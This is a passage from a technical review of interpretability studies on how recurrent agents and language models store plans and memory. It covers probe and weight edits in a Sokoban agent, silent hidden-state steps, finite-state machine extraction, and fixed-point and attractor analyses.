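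When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing the memory, the agent usually dropped the inferior plan and formed a better one. They suggest that their edits left contradictions, because they changed the memory only at the current square of the box, target or agent. The rest of the hidden state still encoded the old plan. They also found that very strong edits could make the agent act at random.

Experiments with extra thinking time show more clearly how the agent uses it. Six extra steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. During the wait, the plan that the box probe read became longer and more accurate. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

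The agent sometimes gave itself thinking time by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs reward. When it began a circle, its decoded plan was worse than at comparable moments (F1 score of 51 versus 68), and then improved about 60% faster per step than usual. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each circle the agent walked with an equal number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same route as before for 30 steps or more. Because this change removed the walking but kept the time, it is good evidence that the agent needed the time for its memory to update.

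### From probes to the network's weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later paper by Taufeeque and three of the same co-authors, reports a manual inspection of all 96 channels of the DRC's hidden state. It identifies 59 that represent future moves and calls them path channels. Some of these are long-term channels, which hold plans for much later. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first box has passed.

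To test whether the agent uses what these channels carry over from earlier steps, they set a channel's previous value to zero at each step and let the network recompute the channel from the current observation and the other channels. This keeps the channel's values closer to those that occurred in training than setting the channel itself to zero would. The proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also tested a random 37 of them, and the proportion still fell by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies on what the path channels retain between moves.

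Writing new values directly into the channels worked better than the earlier probe edits. The success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own movement, and slightly, from 82.5% to 86.3%, for boxes. The agent had been using information about its own path even when the earlier edits failed, but the probe's direction was a poor way to change that information. According to Taufeeque and his co-authors, the probes had also given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Even 53.2% may be too low, because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and its movement channels don't matter then.

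Edits to the channels for the next action succeeded about 99% of the time. They are weaker evidence about memory, because these channels are the last stage before the network chooses a move.

The weights show how the agent builds a plan. The layers that process the board first put small activations into the path channels near boxes, targets and the agent. Other weights extend these into paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When there are two possible paths for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

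Taufeeque and his co-authors tested parts of this account by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, they set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active instead of one. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The studies disagree about whether this process is a search. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search that starts from both ends and develops several routes in parallel. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the DRC does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, because they had found neither simultaneous plans nor values attached to them. The 2025 study did find competing routes active at the same time, and it describes the activations as similar to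 values, but with important differences. For example, they do not fall as a route gets longer. The agent still tends to prefer short routes, because these connect a box to a target sooner.

The 2025 study analyses one trained network in detail. Its main patterns reappeared in four others, but 21 of the 96 channels remain hard to interpret.

### Zeros and random vectors in a language model

A language model usually reasons by writing text and reading it back. Some newer models can also carry out steps without text, by feeding the hidden state from their last layer back in as the next input. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model of this kind to solve mathematics problems. The model writes ordinary text, but it can output one marker to start a block of these steps and another to end it. The last stage of training,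 Switch-GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct answers.

To test whether the silent steps matter, they replaced the hidden state at every one of them with zeros or with a random vector of the same length. In a third condition, they skipped the steps. They focused on problems the model had solved with the help of silent steps, so its normal accuracy on these is 100% by construction.

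| Change to the silent steps | Accuracy on those problems | Points lost | Accuracy on all tested problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 33.3% | 66.7 | 42% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 90.5% | 9.5 | 72% |
| Steps skipped | 81.0% | 19.0 | 70% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the silent steps perform causally important computation specific to the problem. They take the small effect of random vectors as evidence that the hidden state is not just any non-zero disturbance, and the larger effect of skipping the steps as evidence that they are not redundant. They suggest that zeros destroy the important transition, while a random vector of the right length preserves the "local geometry".

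More likely, the model did so much worse with zeros because it needs an input of roughly normal size, and an all-zero input is too unlike anything in its training. A random vector contains nothing about the problem, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it will be almost perpendicular to the hidden state it replaces. Yet with random vectors the model still solved nine problems out of ten. If the answer depended heavily on the specific content of the hidden state, random vectors should have done nearly as much damage as zeros.

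The loss of 9.5 points is the better estimate of what the specific content contributes, but it is uncertain. Part of the loss may occur because random vectors are unfamiliar inputs too. The estimate may also be too low, because the model may recover in its long text solution what it lost in the silent steps.

Skipping the steps hurt performance more than filling them with random vectors, which suggests that having the steps may help the model whatever they contain. But the percentages would fit a group of just 21 problems, of which the model lost 14 when the steps were filled with zeros, 4 when they were skipped and 2 when they were filled with random vectors. If the group was that small, skipping and random vectors differ by only two problems, and the difference nearly disappears across all tested problems.

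Yang and colleagues also translated the hidden states into the words they most resembled. At the first silent step of a trigonometry problem, these included "inverse", "arc" and "angle". This suggests that the state encodes something about the problem, but they call the method qualitative. They add that their reinforcement learning did not adjust the silent steps directly, so what the steps contain was mostly determined by an earlier stage of training on worked solutions.

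Swapping hidden states between problems would separate the effect of content from the effect of size more cleanly. The swapped-in state would have a normal size and structure but the wrong content. As a control, the experimenter would copy in the model's hidden states from a reworded version of the same problem. If accuracy fell much further with states from a different problem, the experimenter could conclude that the answer depends on what the silent steps contain.

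## Extracting a simpler equivalent of the memory

Probes and edits target one piece of a memory at a time, which the experimenter has to choose. Some researchers have instead tried to replace the whole hidden state with something a person can read in full, either a diagram with a limited number of states or a simple description of how the hidden state changes over time.

### The Tiger policy as a machine

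A finite-state machine is a state machine with a fixed list of states. In a Moore machine, each state also has its own action. The five-node plan graph for the Tiger problem, which opens a door at a lead of two sounds, is a machine of this kind:

| State | Action | Next state after "left" | Next state after "right" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | listen | Left +1 | Right +1 |
| Left +1 | listen | Left +2 | Level |
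| Right +1 | listen | Level | Right +2 |
| Left +2 | open the right-hand door | Level (new round) | Level (new round) |
| Right +2 | open the left-hand door | Level (new round) | Level (new round) |

Suppose a network follows this policy but has three different hidden states for a level count: one at the start, one after "left, right" and one after "right, left". Its full machine has seven states. A standard procedure removes the redundant ones:

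1. Group the states by action. Five of them listen, one opens the right-hand door and one opens the left-hand door.
2. Split a group if the same sound takes its members to different groups. Another "left" takes "Left +1" to an opening state and the other listening states to more listening, so "Left +1" gets its own group. "Right +1" does too, for the same reason.
3. Repeat until no group splits. The three level states lead to the same groups after every sound, so they become one state.

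The result is the five-state machine in the table. It acts exactly as the network does but no longer shows that the network distinguished the two orders. A minimal machine therefore describes the memory that the policy needs, which may be less than the agent has.

### From hidden states to codes

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted such machines from trained agents:

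1. Run the agent and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train two small networks, one for hidden states and one for features, to compress each vector into a code and rebuild the vector from the code. Every entry of a code is −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both networks into the agent, so that everything it sees or remembers has to pass through a code.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the new agent to reproduce the original agent's action probabilities.
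5. Run the new agent, list the transitions that occur, and merge equivalent states and observations.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on tasks for which they knew the smallest machine. In Mode Counter, the environment switches between four hidden modes, and the agent has to name the current one at every step. In one version the observation is enough, in another the agent has to count steps without any useful observation, and in a third it has to use both the observation and the count. The smallest machines for these versions have four, ten and ten states, respectively. They recovered these machines in 11 of 12 tests. In the remaining test, which used the shortest codes, the extracted machine had 50 states and was 98% accurate.

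Short codes also gave poor results when the network had to accept strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. Codes with 8 entries produced a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy, while codes with 16 entries produced the correct machine with four states. A large machine can therefore result from poor compression rather than a complicated memory.

For Atari games, they used codes with at least 64 entries for the hidden state. The table shows one of their four settings.

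| Game | Original score | Score with codes | States before merging | States after merging | Observations after merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

The machines for Freeway and Bowling have only one observation, so their actions can't depend on the screen. In Freeway the agent always moves up, and in Bowling it plays a fixed sequence and then repeats a loop. In Pong, each observation leads to the same next state regardless of the current state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't need memory.

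The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare moments that the compression networks rebuilt badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the agent with codes never did. This happened even though Koul and colleagues had added random actions to the recorded runs to make them more varied.

The conclusion about Pong also has a weakness. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same game. Before merging, the Pong machine had 380 states and 374 observations, which suggests that most observations occurred in only one state. A complete table would have 142,120 entries, one for each pair of state and observation, and the recorded runs could have filled only a small part of it. The merging algorithm was designed for incomplete tables and can fill a blank with any entry that allows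 two states to merge. If nearly every observation occurs in only one state, a rule that looks up an action for each observation will reproduce the game, whether or not the network used its memory.

### Branches that made no difference

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue that the merged machines are misleading to interpret. In their merged machine for Ms. Pac-Man, a single state covered an early screen full of rewards, one with a ghost close by, one with no threat and one from near the end of the game. The merging had preserved the machine's actions but combined situations that a person would keep apart.

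They therefore start from the unmerged machine and simplify only the drawing. For example, they draw a single arrow in place of an unbranched chain of states, or in place of parallel arrows between the same two states. This leaves the decision points, the states from which the next state depends on the observation.

In Pong, this left one decision point, which the agent reached once per round and from which it entered one of three loops. To find out what the choice depended on, Danesh and colleagues calculated which pixels accounted for the difference between two screens that led to different loops. The pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, which would suggest sensible play if the two screens weren't almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate loop for each.

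They then tested whether the branches mattered by removing them, starting with the least visited branch at each decision point. For each removal, they sent the machine down the most common branch instead and kept the change if the machine still scored about as well. They call this functional pruning.

| Task | Unmerged: states | Unmerged: decision points | Unmerged: score | Pruned: decision points | Pruned: score | Merged: states | Merged: score |
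| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | −77.1 | 2 | −80.7 | 3 | −80 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 500 | 2 | 500 | 3 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 204.9 | 230 | 197.3 | 19 | 147 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 4 | 60 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 3,060 | 0 | 3,080 | 9 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 1,820 | 0 | 1,820 | 11 | 1,820 |

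Pruning left no decision points in any of the seven Atari games studied, and the score did not fall. The pruned machines play a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen. Agents trained with a newer algorithm, R2D2, gave the same result.

The merged machine for Pong needs no memory, while the pruned one needs no observations. Both can reproduce the same deterministic game, so neither shows which of the two the network relied on. Resetting the hidden state or replacing the screen mid-game would test this more directly.

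The three control tasks start from random positions, so a fixed sequence of actions is not enough to solve them. In CartPole, the pruned machine mostly switches between a "push left" state and a "push right" state, depending on the pole's velocity and angle. The agent observes both the velocity and the angle, so the two states aren't evidence of memory. A Moore machine needs at least one state per action even if the policy it describes is memoryless.

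In Lunar Lander, merging lowered the score from 204.9 to 147, although it is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged. Chance may explain part of the drop, but a random task also produces transitions missing from the recorded runs, and the merged machine responds to these arbitrarily. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to Atari, the state sequences from different episodes overlapped very little. They suspect that either their method fails in this setting or the networks store many fixed patterns and follow whichever is closest to the current input.

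### Controllers with a verified score

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extract finite-state machines to handle tasks whose probabilities are known but which are too large for exact planning. Their system, Lexpop, trains an LSTM agent by reinforcement learning, records more than a million steps of its behaviour and builds a small controller that imitates the agent.

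The controller's action can depend on both its memory node and the current observation, so it often needs fewer nodes than a Moore machine has states. Three nodes are enough for the Tiger problem, one for when the "left" and "right" observations are level, one for when "left" is one ahead, and one for when "right" is one ahead. If the controller receives another "left" when "left" is already one ahead, it opens the right-hand door and returns to the level node.

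Lexpop has two methods of extraction. Alergia, an older algorithm, arranges all recorded histories in a tree and merges branches if the agent's later behaviour does not differ significantly between them. SIG trains a new recurrent network, with memory limited to a chosen number of nodes, to imitate the agent, then extracts the controller from that network.

A controller with $N$ nodes and a task with $S$ states together form a Markov chain with at most $S \times N$ states. The program Storm can calculate the chain's expected score from the task's probabilities. The LSTM agent's hidden state is continuous, so Hudák and colleagues had to estimate its score from simulations. They compared both scores with that of SAYNT, a planner that uses the known probabilities. In the last three rows, the score is the probability of reaching a target.

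| Task | States | SAYNT | LSTM agent (simulated) | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (nodes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| Network | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
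| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

The verified score is guaranteed for the controller if the task's probabilities are right, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the LSTM agent or how closely the two agree. If a finite controller can describe the agent's behaviour exactly, Alergia converges to it with unlimited data. SIG has no such guarantee, but its scores were as good as Alergia's or better in most tasks.

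We can learn little about the LSTM's memory from these controllers. Hudák and colleagues chose the three-node limit themselves, and they gave SIG a large network so that it could use as little memory as possible. Both methods also use only observations and actions, so nothing connects a node to a particular hidden state. A test like the state-machine simulation of Mikulik and colleagues would need that connection.

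The cases where extraction fell short are more informative. In a harder setting, one controller has to handle up to 12,000 variants of a task and is scored on its worst variant. Hudák and colleagues repeatedly train the agent, extract a controller, find its worst variant and add that variant to the training set. In one large obstacle-avoidance task, the agent kept improving while the extracted controllers lagged further behind. When the imitating network could use a continuous memory instead of at most ten nodes, it matched the agent. The agent's policy on this task therefore probably depends on distinctions that ten nodes cannot represent.

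### Where a hidden state comes to rest

A memory may also hold a smoothly varying quantity, such as the log-odds in the Tiger problem, which a list of states describes only coarsely. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) instead studies how the hidden state moves.

A fixed point is a hidden state that the network's update leaves unchanged when the input stays constant. If $F$ is the update rule, one can find such points by minimising the squared distance between a hidden state and its successor,

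$$q(h) = \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

starting from many hidden states that the network visits in normal use. Simply running the network would find only the stable fixed points, which attract nearby states. The minimisation also finds saddles, which attract from most directions and repel along a few.

Near a fixed point $h^*$, the update is approximately linear. A small deviation $\Delta h = h - h^*$ changes according to

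$$\Delta h_t \approx J\, \Delta h_{t-1}$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $F$. Along each eigenvector of $J$, every step multiplies the deviation by the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $|\lambda| < 1$, the deviation falls to about 37% of its size in

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln |\lambda|\big|}$$

steps. That is about 9.5 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9, 99.5 for 0.99 and 999.5 for 0.999. This is the same arithmetic as for the decay factors of a linear recurrent unit, except that in a nonlinear network the eigenvalues differ from one fixed point to another.

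Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Occasional pulses of +1 or −1 arrive on three channels, and the network has to keep reporting the latest pulse on each. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits, and most of the others were saddles on the boundaries between them. When they reduced the size of a pulse, the hidden state moved toward a saddle and then fell back to the old memory. A strong enough pulse pushed it past the saddle to the new memory. Without noise, such a memory lasts until the next strong pulse. An agent in Bakker's T-maze could remember the sign's direction this way through a corridor of any length.

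Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could take any value, so it needed to remember two continuous numbers. Its hidden states settled on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where they drifted instead of stopping. The drift became visible over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but a typical trial took about 30 seconds, so a slowly fading memory was good enough for this task.

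### Adding up evidence along a line

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams et al., 2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. For each architecture, it found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. Positive words pushed the hidden state toward one end and negative words toward the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The state's position along this curve, called a line attractor, works as a running total, like the log-odds in the Tiger problem.

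In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest-decaying direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. Over the average review of 175 words, the slowest direction keeps about 84% of an early word's effect and the next two keep about 17%. The network can therefore carry a total through most reviews but will lose much of its other information about how they began.

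One hidden state can also hold memories with different lifetimes. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) trained a network on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of only the next word and "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four. The network again had a line attractor for the total sentiment, plus separate directions in which the effects of these two words decayed quickly.

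### Loops in trained agents

An agent's observations depend on its actions, so an analysis that holds the input constant describes its situation poorly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the agent and its environment as a single system in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained agents on mazes and on the Procgen video games, where an agent faces the same level for several episodes and keeps its memory between them.

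Once an agent had worked out a level and was repeating its solution, its hidden state moved in a closed loop. When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state or the environment, the agent soon returned to the same loop, so the loop is a limit cycle. They also ran pairs of nearly identical systems for 1,000 steps and measured the average of $\ln(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$, where $\delta_t$ is the distance between the two at step $t$. The average was negative for trained agents, which means the pairs converged, and positive for networks with random weights.

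Li and colleagues suggest that these loops help explain why recurrent agents are robust and generalise well. But the loops could arise simply because the agent walks the same route in every episode. Its memory then receives the same observations each time, and any network whose old inputs fade will settle into a loop under those conditions. Li and colleagues also describe the repeated episodes as a rhythm that the network falls into. The comparison with random networks doesn't rule out this explanation, because an untrained agent has no successful route to repeat.

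Convergence also limits what such a memory can retain. If small differences between hidden states disappear, the agent can't use them to store a finely graded quantity for long. It can still remember which of several loops its hidden state is in, much as the three-bit network remembers which of eight points its state is at. Li and colleagues found that different loops correspond to different behaviour, and that similar behaviour goes with loops of similar shape. But similar behaviour also produces similar observations, which could explain the similar shapes without any learned organisation of memory.

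### Return, actions and unseen histories

A replacement can earn the same return as the agent while choosing different actions. Functional pruning depends on this, since it changes the machine's choices and checks only the return. A replacement can also choose the same actions as the agent in every recorded run and still act differently in situations those runs don't cover.

Suppose a Tiger agent keeps a leaky count, multiplying the old total by 0.8 before it adds 1 for a "left" or subtracts 1 for a "right". It opens a door when the total reaches 1.6 or -1.6. Two "lefts" give 1.8, so it opens the right-hand door. For the first five sounds of a round, it acts exactly like the five-state machine.

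The machine and the agent first differ after "left, right, left, right, left, left". With left two ahead, the machine opens the door, but the agent keeps listening because its total is only 1.59. These differences occur in about 1.4% of rounds and change the average return per round by a few hundredths at most. About three-quarters of 20-round samples would contain none of them, and an experimenter with such a sample could conclude that the agent had exactly five memory states.

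The dynamical method would show that something was wrong, because the agent's total has a time constant of about 4.5 sounds, whereas the machine's count never fades. The method also needs its own checks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a linear approximation predicted the network's next hidden state with little error at each step. But errors along a line attractor hardly decay, so small ones can add up over a long text. Sussillo and Barak ran their linear approximation through whole transitions and found a mean squared error of 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous one into the older position.

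An experimenter can test unseen histories by choosing the observations instead of letting the simulator generate them. For the Tiger agent, there are only 64 sequences of six sounds. Playing each one to the agent and the machine until either opens a door would reveal the difference.
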